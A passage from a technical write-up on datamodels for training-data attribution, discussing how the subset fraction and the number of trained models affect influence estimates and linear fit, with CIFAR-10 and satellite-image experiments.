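| 0.75 | 91.8% | 31.2% |
| 1 (all data) | 93.0% | 33.8% |

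A CIFAR-10 model trained at α = 0.1 makes about four times as many errors as one trained on the full training set, so the datamodel weights at that fraction describe what influences a weaker model. The weaker model may rely on color and background where a better one recognizes the shape of a wing, so different training images could matter to it even if none were redundant. It could also miss the resemblance between a target and a rare training image, which would explain why datamodels at α = 0.5 sometimes identify close matches that those at α = 0.1 do not.

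The same fraction can also leave very different numbers of images per class in different datasets. At α = 0.1, a CIFAR-10 subset has about 500 images per class. FMoW has 21,404 training images in 62 classes, so even at α = 0.2 a subset has only about 70 per class. Models trained on these FMoW subsets have less than half the accuracy of models trained on all the data. A fraction that works on CIFAR-10 may be far too low for a smaller dataset or one with more classes.

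Very small subsets can also make rankings of training examples depend on the convention used to handle those subsets. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) compared rankings under different conventions. Shapley rankings, which give very small subsets substantial weight, changed considerably, while Banzhaf rankings, which correspond to α = 0.5, were much more stable. With 50,000 examples, α = 0.1 gives subsets large enough to avoid this problem, but with a few hundred examples it may not.

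### Evidence from outside the datamodels work

Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, tested whether the most valuable examples depend on the size of the training set. They measured how much adding one example to a random set of s others reduces the error on test data. On average, this contribution was close to

$$\frac{c}{s^{b}}$$

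where c and b are constants that differ between examples. The formula explained over 90% of the variation in average contributions, on three datasets and with three types of model. Most values of b were around 1 to 1.5.

This spread is enough to reverse the ranking of two examples. When the training set grows tenfold, the contribution of an example with b = 1 falls to a tenth of its original value, while that of an example with b = 1.5 falls to about a thirtieth. An example with b = 1.5 that starts out twice as valuable as one with b = 1 can therefore end up well behind it.

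They also tested whether this matters in practice by choosing 20 examples from a pool of 1,000 to add to an existing random training set. On CIFAR-10, with 100 examples already in the set, adding the 20 with the highest predicted value at that size raised accuracy by 3.28 percentage points. Adding the 20 with the highest predicted value at size 1,000 raised it by 1.99 points, about the same as a random choice. With 1,000 examples already in the set, the examples chosen for size 1,000 raised accuracy by 0.17 points, and those chosen for size 100 raised it by 0.05. The pattern was the same for movie reviews, but the two choices differed little on a dataset of particle-physics measurements.

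These experiments remove part of the confounding with model quality. For images and text, Covert and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features from a fixed network, so a small subset could not change those features. The rankings still depended on subset size. But accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 75.5% with 100 examples to 85.4% with 1,000, so model quality was not constant. Covert and colleagues measured error over a whole test set and left effects on single predictions to future work.

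For logistic regression, contributions fell more slowly with set size for examples near the class boundary. A suggested explanation is that every example in a small set helps to locate the boundary, while only nearby examples still refine it in a large set. This resembles the local–global hypothesis, except that the relevant distance is to the boundary rather than to a particular target.

The best evidence on redundant groups comes from planted data. Lin and colleagues added a small red square to 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images so that models would learn to assign images with the square to a false class. They trained models on subsets of many sizes and recorded the score for the false class on a test image with the square. Removing up to half the training data at random had no visible effect on this score. The score varied with subset size between about 10% and 50% of the data,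 where a subset would contain roughly 5 to 25 of the training images with the square.

Here the group is known, and above α = 0.5 its members have almost no individual effect even though the group controls the prediction. Weak models probably don't explain this, because the individual effects disappear at the fractions where models are best. The result supports using low or middle fractions for redundant groups. It agrees with the handwritten-digit test in the previous section, where α = 0.5 alone missed most of the poisoned sources.

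For language models, there seems to be no published comparison of the top training examples at several fractions. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) shows why one would be useful. It measured self-influence, the effect of including a training record on the model's output for that same record, which is a common metric for memorization. Records with near-duplicates had an average self-influence of 0.495, against 1.410 for unique records, but they were easier to extract from the model. Using self-influence to find the records most at risk of extraction would therefore miss some of the worst cases.

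In one example from the same work, a record and its four artificial near-duplicates still had the five largest influences on the model's output for that record. Redundant records can therefore lose much of their influence and still rank highest if no other record has more.

Later work on memorization often uses a single fraction. For example, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) estimated memorization scores from 100 models, each trained on 80% of the data. Such scores can show that rare examples have large effects at that fraction, but not whether the same examples would have the largest effects at another.

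The data for a direct test on images already exist. *datamodels data* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) is a public release for CIFAR-10 and FMoW that, according to the datamodels paper, includes fitted datamodels and the raw predictions of four million networks. Anyone could use it to count how many of a target's top ten training images are the same at two fractions. Fitting two datamodels at the same fraction, each on a separate half of the networks, would also show how much of the disagreement is due to noise.

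### Setting the fraction

A small pilot can rule out bad fractions before the full set of models is trained. It involves training a modest number of models at each of several fractions, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and plotting the average margin on the target against α. The slope of this curve is the sum of the datamodel weights, as the previous section explained. Where the margin rises steeply, the training examples have a large combined effect. Where it is flat, the examples may have little influence, or their positive and negative weights may cancel.

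In *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) plotted similar curves for accuracy. They trained 2,000 models at each fraction from 10% to 90% and tested each model on the examples it had not trained on. Models classified the most typical images correctly even at low fractions, but still failed on the most unusual or mislabeled ones at 90%. More data sometimes made them worse on ambiguous images. At any one fraction, many examples can therefore have accuracy near 0% or 100%.

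Jiang and colleagues also ranked examples by how reliably models classify them, and looked for the fraction whose ranking best matched the average over all fractions. It was 10% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 30% for CIFAR-10, and 40% or 50% for CIFAR-100 (which has a hundred classes). They conclude that harder datasets need larger subsets, and chose 70% for ImageNet. Their ranking measures how hard an example is to classify, rather than which training examples influence it, but the lesson also applies to influence. If models trained on a low fraction perform badly, the fraction should go up even when the question is about large groups.

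When the pilot leaves two plausible fractions, fitting datamodels at both is safer. Images near the top of both lists are worth studying more closely. An image that appears only at the lower fraction may belong to a redundant group, which can be checked by removing the whole group and retraining. Any published list of influential examples should include its α, because the influences are estimated for training sets of that size.

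The ranges below are starting points for a dataset like CIFAR-10. They are judgments based on the evidence above, and no experiment has established their exact limits.

| What the user wants to find | α to try | Support from theory | Support from experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several near-duplicates that can replace one another | 0.1–0.3 | Strong: the weights fall as α rises | Moderate: planted groups in Lin and colleagues; selected images in Ilyas and colleagues |
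| Rare cases that depend on one or a few images | 0.5–0.8 | Strong if all the images are needed; a lone image may have the same weight at every α | Limited: Feldman and Zhang found many such pairs at 0.7 |
| Broad subpopulations | 0.1–0.3, or higher if the models are poor | Moderate: depends on how much of the group a model needs | Limited: the simulation, and clusters judged by eye |
| The leave-one-out effect | 0.9 or higher | Strong: the weight approaches this effect as α approaches 1 | Little: effects are often too small to separate from training noise |

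## How many models each fraction needs

The subset fraction determines which average effect a datamodel weight measures, and training more models makes the estimate of that effect more precise. With too few models, irrelevant training examples rank at the top by chance.

### The error in one weight

The simplest estimate of a weight is the difference of means, the average output with example i minus the average without it. Of m models, about mα include the example and m(1 − α) lack it. If outputs within each group have variance s², the two averages have variances s²/(mα) and s²/(m(1 − α)). The variance of their difference is the sum:

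$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_i)\approx\frac{s^2}{m\alpha}+\frac{s^2}{m(1-\alpha)}=\frac{s^2}{m\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

Here s² includes everything that example i doesn't explain: training noise, the effects of all the other examples, and their interactions. Nearly the same formula applies to an unpenalized regression, but with a smaller s², because the regression accounts for the other examples' separate effects. It also has to estimate n weights at once, which replaces m in the formula with about m − n. This correction is small when there are many more models than training examples, and large when the two numbers are close.

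The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error in a weight. With 50,000 training examples, about 1,100 estimates will exceed their true values by more than two standard errors through chance alone, about 70 by more than three, and one or two by more than four. A weight therefore has to be around four standard errors to stand out in a list of top examples.

### Fixed models or fixed compute

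For a given number of models, the variance is lowest at α = 0.5, where α(1 − α) is highest. Half the models are then trained on each example. At α = 0.1 or 0.9, the variance is 2.8 times as large.

But models trained on less data are cheaper. Suppose that training cost is proportional to the amount of data, and let C be the budget, measured in models trained on the full dataset. A model at fraction α costs α of a full one, so the budget pays for m = C/α models and the variance becomes

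$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_i)\approx\frac{s^2}{C(1-\alpha)}$$

This favors small fractions only moderately. Lowering α from 0.5 can at most halve the variance, while raising it to 0.9 multiplies the variance by five. The table shows how many models are needed to estimate a weight of 0.05s with a standard error one quarter of its size.

| α | Models needed | Cost in full-dataset equivalents |
|---|---|---|
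| 0.1 | 71,000 | 7,100 |
| 0.2 | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.5 | 25,600 | 12,800 |
| 0.75 | 34,100 | 25,600 |
| 0.9 | 71,000 | 64,000 |

### Where the calculation breaks down

The table assumes that the weight is the same size at every fraction, and this assumption is often badly wrong. For three complementary examples that are all needed for an output of 1, each weight is 0.01 at α = 0.1 and 0.25 at α = 0.5, so detecting it would take about 350 times as much compute at α = 0.1 as at α = 0.5. For ten redundant examples, α = 0.5 would instead take about 70,000 times as much compute as α = 0.1. The choice of fraction should therefore depend first on the kind of influence being studied. The compute saved by using small subsets matters only when choosing between fractions that suit the question about equally well.

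The calculation also assumes that s² is the same at every fraction. It may be larger at small fractions, because models trained on small subsets may vary more between seeds and examples may interact more strongly. If s² is more than 1.8 times as large at α = 0.1 as at α = 0.5, the smaller fraction loses its advantage even at equal compute. Training a few hundred models at each fraction gives a rough check, since the variance of their outputs is an upper limit on s².

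Finally, cost isn't strictly proportional to data. Every model has some fixed cost for starting up and for computing its outputs on the targets. If this fixed cost is h times the cost of training on the full dataset, the variance for a given budget is proportional to (α + h)/(α(1 − α)), which is smallest at

$$\alpha=\sqrt{h^2+h}-h$$

When h is very large, only the number of models matters and the best fraction is 0.5. When h is zero, the smallest possible subsets are best under the formula. Ilyas and colleagues trained each of their CIFAR-10 models for 24 passes over its training data, then evaluated it on 60,000 images. If training on an image takes about three times as much compute as evaluating it, h is about 0.017 and the best fraction is about 0.11. Fractions much below 0.1 would then waste compute, and the models would also be inaccurate.

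The regression also takes more memory and time as the number of models grows. At α = 0.5, the inclusion vectors and margins take up about 60 GB, and at α = 0.1 they take up five times as much. Standard lasso software ran out of memory or didn't finish in a reasonable time, so Ilyas and colleagues wrote their own solver.

### The CIFAR-10 pools

Ilyas and colleagues trained different numbers of CIFAR-10 models at the four fractions. The last column comes from the variance formula, again with the same s² throughout.

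| α | Models trained | Full-dataset equivalents | Models with / without a given example | Standard error, as a multiple of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,500,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 / 1,350,000 | 0.0027 |
| 0.2 | 750,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 / 600,000 | 0.0029 |
| 0.5 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 / 150,000 | 0.0037 |
| 0.75 | 600,000 | 450,000 | 450,000 / 150,000 | 0.0030 |

The first three pools took the same amount of compute, but the standard error is about a third larger at α = 0.5 than at α = 0.1. Matching the α = 0.1 precision at α = 0.5 would take 540,000 models instead of 300,000. At α = 0.75, the same compute budget of 150,000 would have covered only 200,000 models, with a standard error of 0.0052. Tripling the budget reduced the standard error to 0.0030.

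Ilyas and colleagues say only that they scaled the number of models using α. In their counts, the smaller of the two groups, models trained with a given example and models trained without it, has 150,000 models at every fraction. Their satellite-image pools follow the same pattern with 75,000. Fixing the size of the smaller group is sensible because that group contributes most of the error, and doing so keeps the variance within a factor of two across fractions.

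At the reported speed of 40,000 models a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, training the pool at α = 0.5 takes seven and a half days. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, all four pools together take about 45 days.

### Feldman and Zhang's compromise

Researchers who want to estimate leave-one-out influence can't choose a fraction by compute alone, because larger subsets give closer estimates. For example, two redundant training examples each have a leave-one-out effect of zero, but each one's datamodel weight is 0.5 of their joint effect at α = 0.5 and 0.3 of it at α = 0.7.

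Feldman and Zhang chose α = 0.7, with 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100. For a given number of models, the variance at α = 0.7 is only 19% higher than at α = 0.5, while at α = 0.9 it would be 178% higher.

A few thousand models were enough because Feldman and Zhang were looking for very large effects. Their output was correctness, which is 0 or 1, so its variance is at most 0.25. The standard error is therefore at most 0.024 with 2,000 models and 0.017 with 4,000. They counted an influence as high only if it was at least 0.15, or about six standard errors on ImageNet. This high threshold is appropriate for tens of millions of same-class pairs of training and test images, but it excludes the many smaller effects that a datamodel needs to predict outputs.

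### From 25,000 models to a usable datamodel

To see what turns this kind of estimate into a good predictor, Ilyas and colleagues changed one thing at a time and tested each version on new subsets of CIFAR-10. The first section gave the correlations for 100,000 models, and the full comparison also includes a smaller pool.

| Estimate | Models | Output | Spearman correlation | AUC for correctness |
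|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 25,000 | Correctness | 0.028 | 0.529 |
| Difference of means | 100,000 | Correctness | 0.053 | 0.555 |
| Difference of means | 100,000 | Margin | 0.213 | 0.653 |
| Lasso | 100,000 | Margin | 0.320 | 0.724 |

The Spearman correlation is the rank correlation reported earlier. The AUC is the probability that the prediction is higher for a model that classifies the target correctly than for one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

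When a datamodel predicts the output for a new subset, the errors in all n weights add up. Each weight contributes its own variance multiplied by α(1 − α), the variance of an inclusion entry. This factor cancels the α(1 − α) in the denominator of the weight's variance, so the total is about ns²/m. For a given s², the noise in the prediction therefore depends on the number of models per training example and not on the subset fraction.

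Let q be the share of the output's variance that a perfect linear datamodel would explain. For a difference of means, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs is then roughly

$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{q+n/m}}$$

The correlation of 0.053 at 100,000 models implies that q is about 0.039. With that q, the formula gives 0.027 for 25,000 models, very close to the measured 0.028. When the noise is this dominant, the correlation grows with the square root of m, so four times as many models only double it. (The formula is for ordinary correlation and a single target, while the table gives rank correlations averaged over test images, so the match is approximate.)

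Ilyas and colleagues describe this first step as crossing from fewer models than training examples to more. That matters for a regression because, without a penalty, it has no unique solution when there are fewer models than weights. A difference of means calculates each weight separately, so 50,000 models is not a threshold for it.

Switching from correctness to margins quadruples the correlation without training any more models. Correctness records only whether the margin is above zero, not how far it is from zero. By the formula, q rises to about 0.175. The AUC also rises, so weights fitted to margins predict correctness better than weights fitted to correctness itself.

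The last step, from a difference of means to the lasso, also uses the same models and lowers the average squared error from 2.052 to 1.382. With unlimited models, the difference of means and plain least squares would give the same weights, but with 100,000 models and 50,000 weights, least squares would probably do worse. Least squares removes the other examples' effects from s², which are only about 17.5% of the variance, but it also replaces m by m − n, which doubles the noise. Most of the lasso's gain therefore probably comes from its penalty, which removes the noise of thousands of weights by setting them to zero.

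If q is about 0.175, no linear datamodel could get a correlation above about 0.42 with the margins of single training runs, no matter how many models it was fitted to. A practitioner who sees a correlation of 0.32 should find out how much of the shortfall from 1 is due to training noise before training a larger pool of models.

### Reusing models and grouping examples

Using one pool of models for every target avoids the most training (see the first section). Ilyas and colleagues kept the subsets and margins but discarded the trained models. With this approach, adding a target later means training the pool again, so the targets have to be chosen in advance.

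When the target is a training image, fewer models can be used because the fit excludes every model trained on that image. This removes a tenth of the models at α = 0.1 and three quarters at α = 0.75, where 150,000 of the 600,000 remain.

Reusing the same models also makes errors similar across targets. Ilyas and colleagues note that a model with an unusually high margin on one picture of a dog is likely to have a high margin on another. If the same training image ranks first for twenty similar dogs, all twenty results could reflect the same chance error. Confirming the image's influence requires other models rather than other targets.

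Grouping training examples reduces the number of weights, because each group enters or leaves the subset as a whole and gets a single weight. The formula for the variance of a weight doesn't change, but a group's effect can be much larger than the effect of any one example in it. If 100 examples each add 0.01 to the margin regardless of the others, the group's weight is 1, and estimating it with the same relative precision takes 10,000 times fewer models. The noise in predictions also falls, from ns²/m to Gs²/m for G groups.

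Grouping also changes what a weight measures. If ten redundant examples always enter together, their group's weight is their full joint effect at every α, but their individual effects can't be separated. Groups should therefore follow a meaningful division, such as documents from one website or photographs of one scene. In a random group, helpful and harmful examples can cancel out. The handwritten-digit test by Lin and colleagues grouped digits by writer.

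### Small proxy models

Another way to save compute is to train smaller models and assume that the data affect large ones similarly. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry tested this assumption for language and image models in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025). They trained language models on ten training distributions, such as Wikipedia, books or text chosen by a selection algorithm, and compared the losses of small and large models on the same test data.

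Khaddaj and colleagues compared a model with 57 million parameters to one with 760 million, which used 175 times as much compute. Across the ten distributions, the small model's loss explained 99% of the variance in the large model's loss on C4 (web text), 89% on the Pile (mixed text) and only 65% on SQuAD (reading comprehension). Proxy models that used 370 times less compute than the large model were less reliable, particularly on SQuAD and TriviaQA (trivia questions).

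These experiments replace all the training data with each new distribution, instead of sampling a fraction of one dataset. Such large changes are easier to track than the effect of a single example. A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 is closer to datamodels. It included removing up to 10% of the training images at random, which corresponds to fractions from 0.9 to 1, as well as removing selected images. The margins of a narrow and a wide network were roughly linearly related, but the experiment covered only four test images.

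Khaddaj and colleagues also calculated TRAK scores from small image classifiers, used as proxies for the largest one, and measured how well the scores predicted the largest classifier's outputs when it was trained on random subsets. They don't state what fraction of the training data each subset contained. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score fell from 0.21 to no lower than 0.19, even with proxies 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller.

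This is encouraging, but scores around 0.2 leave most of the variation in outputs unpredicted. If errors in TRAK's approximation already limit the score, a proxy that gets some influences wrong may barely lower the score. Khaddaj and colleagues say the trade-off could change with better attribution methods. They also didn't fit datamodels by retraining, so their results don't show how well a proxy's datamodel weights carry over.

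If a proxy model takes a tenth as much compute to train, the same compute can train ten times as many models, which cuts the standard error by a factor of about 3.2. But training more proxies doesn't remove a real difference between small and large models. Before relying on proxies, it's worth training the large model on a modest number of the same subsets to check that its margins follow the proxy's predictions.

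Feldman and Zhang tried a more drastic shortcut, which failed. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal features, and retrained only the last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 training images with a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The network had already learned its features from every image, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer removed little of its influence.

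### Signs of too few models

Overfitting is the clearest sign. A regression with many weights can fit the chance variation in its own subsets, so its error is low on those and high on new ones. For plain least squares, the expected squared errors are about

$$s^2\left(1-\frac{n}{m}\right)\ \text{on the fitted subsets,}\qquad s^2\,\frac{m}{m-n}\ \text{on new ones}$$

With 50,000 training examples and 100,000 models, the error on new subsets is four times the error on the subsets used for fitting. With 300,000 models, the ratio is still 1.44.

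Ilyas and colleagues found that, without a penalty, datamodels fitted to 300,000 models predicted new subsets worse than datamodels fitted to 10,000 models with a tuned penalty. The earlier estimate of q explains why this is possible. If a linear datamodel can explain only about 17.5% of the variance in a single run's margin, the error of the unpenalized fit on new subsets is 0.825 × 1.2, or 99% of the total variance, which is hardly better than predicting the same margin for every subset.

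Tuning the penalty λ also requires models. Ilyas and colleagues held out 50,000 models from each pool, tried 100 values of λ for each target, and refitted on the whole pool with the best value. An unbiased final test requires further models that weren't used for tuning.

It also helps to refit the datamodel on a quarter of the pool, then half, then all of it, and plot the error on held-out subsets. If the error is still falling steeply at the full pool, more models would help. If it has leveled off, the remaining error comes from training noise or from effects that a linear datamodel can't represent.

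Low prediction error doesn't guarantee a reliable list of top examples, so the list should be checked separately. One way is to split the pool into two random halves, fit a datamodel to each with the same α, and count how many of the top ten training examples they share. Feldman and Zhang made a similar comparison on CIFAR-100 using two separate runs of 2,000 models each. The runs yielded 1,095 and 1,062 high-influence pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each run also appeared in the other. Agreement was clearly worse at an influence threshold of around 0.1, which is partly why they chose 0.15.

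Estimates from half the pool are noisier than estimates from all of it, so this check is somewhat strict. A weight four standard errors from zero in the full pool is only 2.8 standard errors from zero in each half, and chance alone would put well over a hundred of 50,000 irrelevant examples above that level. The example's rank could therefore differ between the halves even though it stands out in the full pool. Examples that rank near the top in both halves are the safest to report, and the others need more models or a direct test by removal and retraining.

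## Checking that a linear prediction fits at the chosen fraction

A linear datamodel can have stable weights and still predict badly. If a training example's effect depends heavily on which others are present, training more models won't make the predictions accurate. Comparing the predictions with the outputs of models trained on new subsets shows how accurate they are.

### A test on fresh subsets

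The test has three steps.

1. Draw M new random subsets of size αn that played no part in fitting the datamodel or tuning λ.
2. Train R models on each subset with different seeds, and average their outputs on each target.
3. For each target separately, compare these averages with the datamodel's predictions.

The subsets used to test the linear prediction should be the same size as those used to fit it. Subsets of a single size give no direct evidence about how the output changes with size, so a test at another size would combine error in the fit at the original size with error from the change in size.

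R² is a useful summary of fit. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the target's output across subsets, so it is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a predictor that always gives the target's average output. Correlation is a looser test because it doesn't penalize predictions for varying too much or too little. With 100 test subsets, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.1, so judging a single target takes more subsets than judging an average over thousands of targets.

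A low R² can have three causes. Let y be the output of one training run on S, f(S) the average output over seeds, g\* the best possible linear datamodel at this α, and ĝ the fitted one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\hat g(S))^2\right]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(y-f(S))^2\right]}_{\text{training noise}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(S)-g^*(S))^2\right]}_{\text{nonlinearity}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(g^*(S)-\hat g(S))^2\right]}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

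The three parts add up because training noise averages to zero on every subset and the errors of the best linear fit are uncorrelated with any linear function of the inclusion vector.

Averaging R runs per subset divides the training noise by R but doesn't change the other parts. Fitting the datamodel to more trained models reduces only the estimation error. Neither changes the nonlinearity, which depends on the fraction, the output and the type of datamodel.

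The CIFAR-10 figures from the previous section give a rough example. With 100,000 models, the lasso's predictions had a correlation of 0.32 with single runs, so they explained about 10% of the variance in those runs. The best linear datamodel would explain about 17.5%, and the difference of 7 or 8 points is due to estimation error. The other 82.5% is due to training noise and nonlinearity together.

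Repeated runs on the same subset can separate noise from nonlinearity. The variance between these runs estimates the noise. When outputs are averaged over R runs, subtracting 1/R of this variance from the mean squared prediction error leaves nonlinearity plus estimation error. Fitting two datamodels to separate halves of the pool helps estimate the estimation error. Half the mean squared difference between their predictions estimates its random part for a pool half the size. This excludes any bias that the two fits share, such as the lasso's shrinkage of large weights.

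### A correlation above 0.99

Ilyas and colleagues ran a test of this kind on CIFAR-10, training 100 models on each held-out subset. The correlation between predicted and average margins was above 0.99. This does not contradict the 0.32, because the two numbers measure different things.

Averaging 100 runs removes 99% of the noise variance, which explains part of the difference but not all of it. If a linear datamodel can explain at most 17.5% of the variance in single runs, its correlation with averages of 100 runs is at most about 0.98 for a typical target, even if all the remaining variance is noise.

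The rest comes from pooling, because Ilyas and colleagues calculated one correlation over all pairs of a target and a subset. Some images have large positive margins in nearly every model and others have negative ones, and a datamodel can reproduce these differences with its constant term alone. Suppose average margins have a standard deviation of 4 across targets, while each target's margin has a standard deviation of 0.5 across subsets. Predicting each target's average margin, whatever the subset, would then give a pooled correlation of 0.992.

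The pooled figure is therefore weak evidence that the weights are good. In one panel, Ilyas and colleagues plot three randomly chosen targets separately and still find a clear linear relationship, which is better evidence. A correlation for each of the 10,000 targets, summarized by its median and worst cases, would show how general this relationship is.

They also compare the datamodels' average squared error at α = 0.5 with a noise floor, the error that would remain even with the exact average margin for every subset. The error falls toward this floor as the number of models grows. If it reached the floor, both estimation error and nonlinearity would be zero.

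An error close to the floor is weaker evidence of a good fit when noise dominates. If all of the 82.5% above is noise, predicting the same margin for every subset gives an error only 21% above the floor. It is fairer to measure how much the datamodel closes the gap between that constant prediction's error and the floor. The lasso with 100,000 models closes a little under 60% of it.

Ilyas and colleagues repeat the pooled plot for CIFAR-10 at all four subset fractions, and for the satellite images. They don't quote a correlation for each fraction, and pooled plots would be a poor way to rank the fractions because differences between targets dominate each plot. Their public data contain single-run margins at every fraction, which are enough to calculate a correlation for each target. A fair comparison would also have to correct for training noise, which may be larger at small fractions.

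### Choosing an output that a linear fit can predict

How well a linear prediction fits depends as much on the choice of output as on the fraction. For over 30% of CIFAR-10 test images, correctness never changes across models, so R² is undefined (see the first section). For the other images, least squares is poorly suited to correctness, which can only be 0 or 1.

Ilyas and colleagues chose among continuous outputs by checking whether the training noise was normally distributed. Least squares works best when it is, because extreme values in a skewed distribution can distort the fit. They trained 200 models on one random subset and tested, for every CIFAR-10 test image, whether the 200 outputs were consistent with a normal distribution. For correctness, the probability of the correct class and the cross-entropy loss, the test rejected normality for almost every image. For margins, the p-values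 were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for normal data.

They call this a heuristic that is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good fit. All 200 models were trained on the same subset, so the test can't show whether the effects of different training examples are additive. Saunshi and colleagues' example of an S-shaped probability, described earlier, gives a more direct reason to prefer margins, because a margin can keep rising after the probability levels off.

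### Measuring nonlinearity without a datamodel

Saunshi and colleagues found a way to estimate the nonlinearity before fitting a datamodel. This can avoid wasting computation on a linear datamodel that turns out to be unsuitable.

Their method builds on the split of f into uncorrelated parts from the section on datamodel weights. Written out, with xᵢ = 1 for an included example and 0 otherwise, the split is

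$$f(S)=\sum_{T}c_T\prod_{i\in T}\frac{x_i-\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

The sum runs over all sets T of training examples, including the empty set, whose coefficient is the average output. Let B_k be the sum of the squared coefficients over all sets of k examples. B₀ is the square of the average output, B₁ is the variance that the best linear datamodel explains, and B₂ + B₃ + … is that datamodel's error.

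We can check this with the two copies of the hairless cat. At α = 0.5, the margin is 2 if either copy is present and −2 if neither is. The constant coefficient is 1, each copy's coefficient is 1, and the pair's is −1. Summing the squared coefficients by degree gives B₀ = 1, B₁ = 2 and B₂ = 1. The variance is B₁ + B₂ = 3, and the best linear fit explains B₁ of it, or two thirds.

To estimate these sums, Saunshi and colleagues train models on pairs of overlapping subsets. They draw the first subset at random. For the second, each example keeps its status (in or out) with probability ρ, and otherwise gets a new random draw. At α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, about 55% of the examples in one subset are also in the other, compared with 50% for unrelated subsets. The average product of the two outputs is

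$$h(\rho)=B_0+B_1\rho+B_2\rho^2+B_3\rho^3+\dots$$

An interaction among k examples contributes in proportion to ρᵏ because it carries over only if all k examples stay in or out of the subset as before. Mathematicians call h the noise stability of f, where "noise" means random changes to the subset, not differences between seeds.

For the cat, h(ρ) = 1 + 2ρ + ρ², so h(0) = 1, h(0.1) = 1.21, h(0.2) = 1.44 and h(1) = 4. A quadratic through these points has a constant term of 1 and a slope of 2 at zero. Subtracting both from h(1) gives the correct error, 1, without using the weights of individual examples. With real data, Saunshi and colleagues fit the curve by least squares and require its coefficients to be nonnegative, because each coefficient is a sum of squares.

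"Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis" proves that the number of training runs needed for this check does not depend on n, the number of training examples. For an error of at most ε, it grows as 1/ε³. Learning a linear datamodel can take on the order of n/ε² runs, though the lasso needs far fewer if only a few examples matter.

The slope of h at ρ = 0 is the difficult part to estimate. Between ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.1, h rises by only about a tenth of B₁, and dividing by 0.1 to get the slope multiplies any random error by ten. Subtracting each target's average output before multiplying the two outputs together should help, because it removes B₀ and leaves the other sums unchanged. At ρ = 1, where the two subsets are identical, the two outputs should come from separate training runs, because squaring a single output would count its training noise as nonlinearity.

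### Almost half the images below 0.1

Saunshi and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at α = 0.5. For each of three values of ρ (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), they trained on 600 pairs of subsets with ten seeds per subset, for a total of 36,000 models. Almost half the images had a normalized error below 0.1. Fitting a cubic instead of a quadratic made little difference. Changing the values of ρ mattered more, and the estimates from two choices of these values had a rank correlation of about 0.8.

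This result looks better than it is because Saunshi and colleagues divide the error by the average squared output, which includes B₀, rather than by the variance. Suppose that a target's margin averages 6 and has a standard deviation of 1 across subsets, and that none of this variation is linear. The normalized error is then 1/37, or about 0.027, even though a linear datamodel would predict none of the differences between subsets.

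The same issue affects their finding that the fit is worse near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero. If the margin in the example averaged 0 instead of 6, with the same variation, the normalized error would rise from 0.027 to 1. Images near the boundary may have stronger interactions, but dividing by the squared output would produce this pattern even if they didn't. Dividing by B₁ + B₂ + … instead gives 1 − R², which is comparable across targets and can be computed from the same training runs.

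Saunshi and colleagues also give a simpler upper limit on the normalized error, which uses a single value of ρ:

$$\frac{1-h(\rho)/h(1)}{1-\rho^2}$$

This upper limit on the error is informative mainly for outputs that are nearly constant. For a perfectly linear output that averages zero, h(0.05)/h(1) = 0.05, so the limit is 0.95 even though the true error is 0.

The models in this experiment trained on 5,000 images, half of a pool of 10,000, and reached about 71% accuracy. In training-set size and accuracy, they are closer to Ilyas and colleagues' models at α = 0.1, which also trained on 5,000 images, than to those at α = 0.5. A result for half of this pool therefore can't be assumed to hold for half of a larger one without a new test.

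### How the fit changes with the fraction

Saunshi and colleagues' caution that f may behave differently at another α applies to the quality of the fit as well as to the weights. If examples interact only in pairs, the coefficient for a pair is its interaction (the change in one example's effect when the other is present) multiplied by α(1 − α). The squared error of the best linear fit is then

$$\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2\sum_{i<j}I_{ij}^2$$

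where I_ij is the interaction between examples i and j. The error is largest at α = 0.5 and equal at α = 0.1 and α = 0.9.

R² may follow a different pattern because the variance to be explained also changes. For the cat copies, the squared error is 0.13 at both α = 0.1 and α = 0.9, but R² falls from 0.95 to 0.18. At α = 0.9, the margin changes only when both copies are missing, which a sum of two separate effects fits poorly.

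The table gives the R² of the best linear datamodel for several idealized groups, assuming no training noise and unlimited models. Each output is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

| Condition for an output of 1 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either of 2 examples | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| both of 2 examples | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| any one of 10 examples | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |
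| at least 3 of 11 examples | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.17 | below 0.01 |
| one of 3 sources for each of 2 facts | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

In these cases, the linear prediction tends to fit best at fractions where the examples also have large weights, which agrees with the earlier advice on choosing α.

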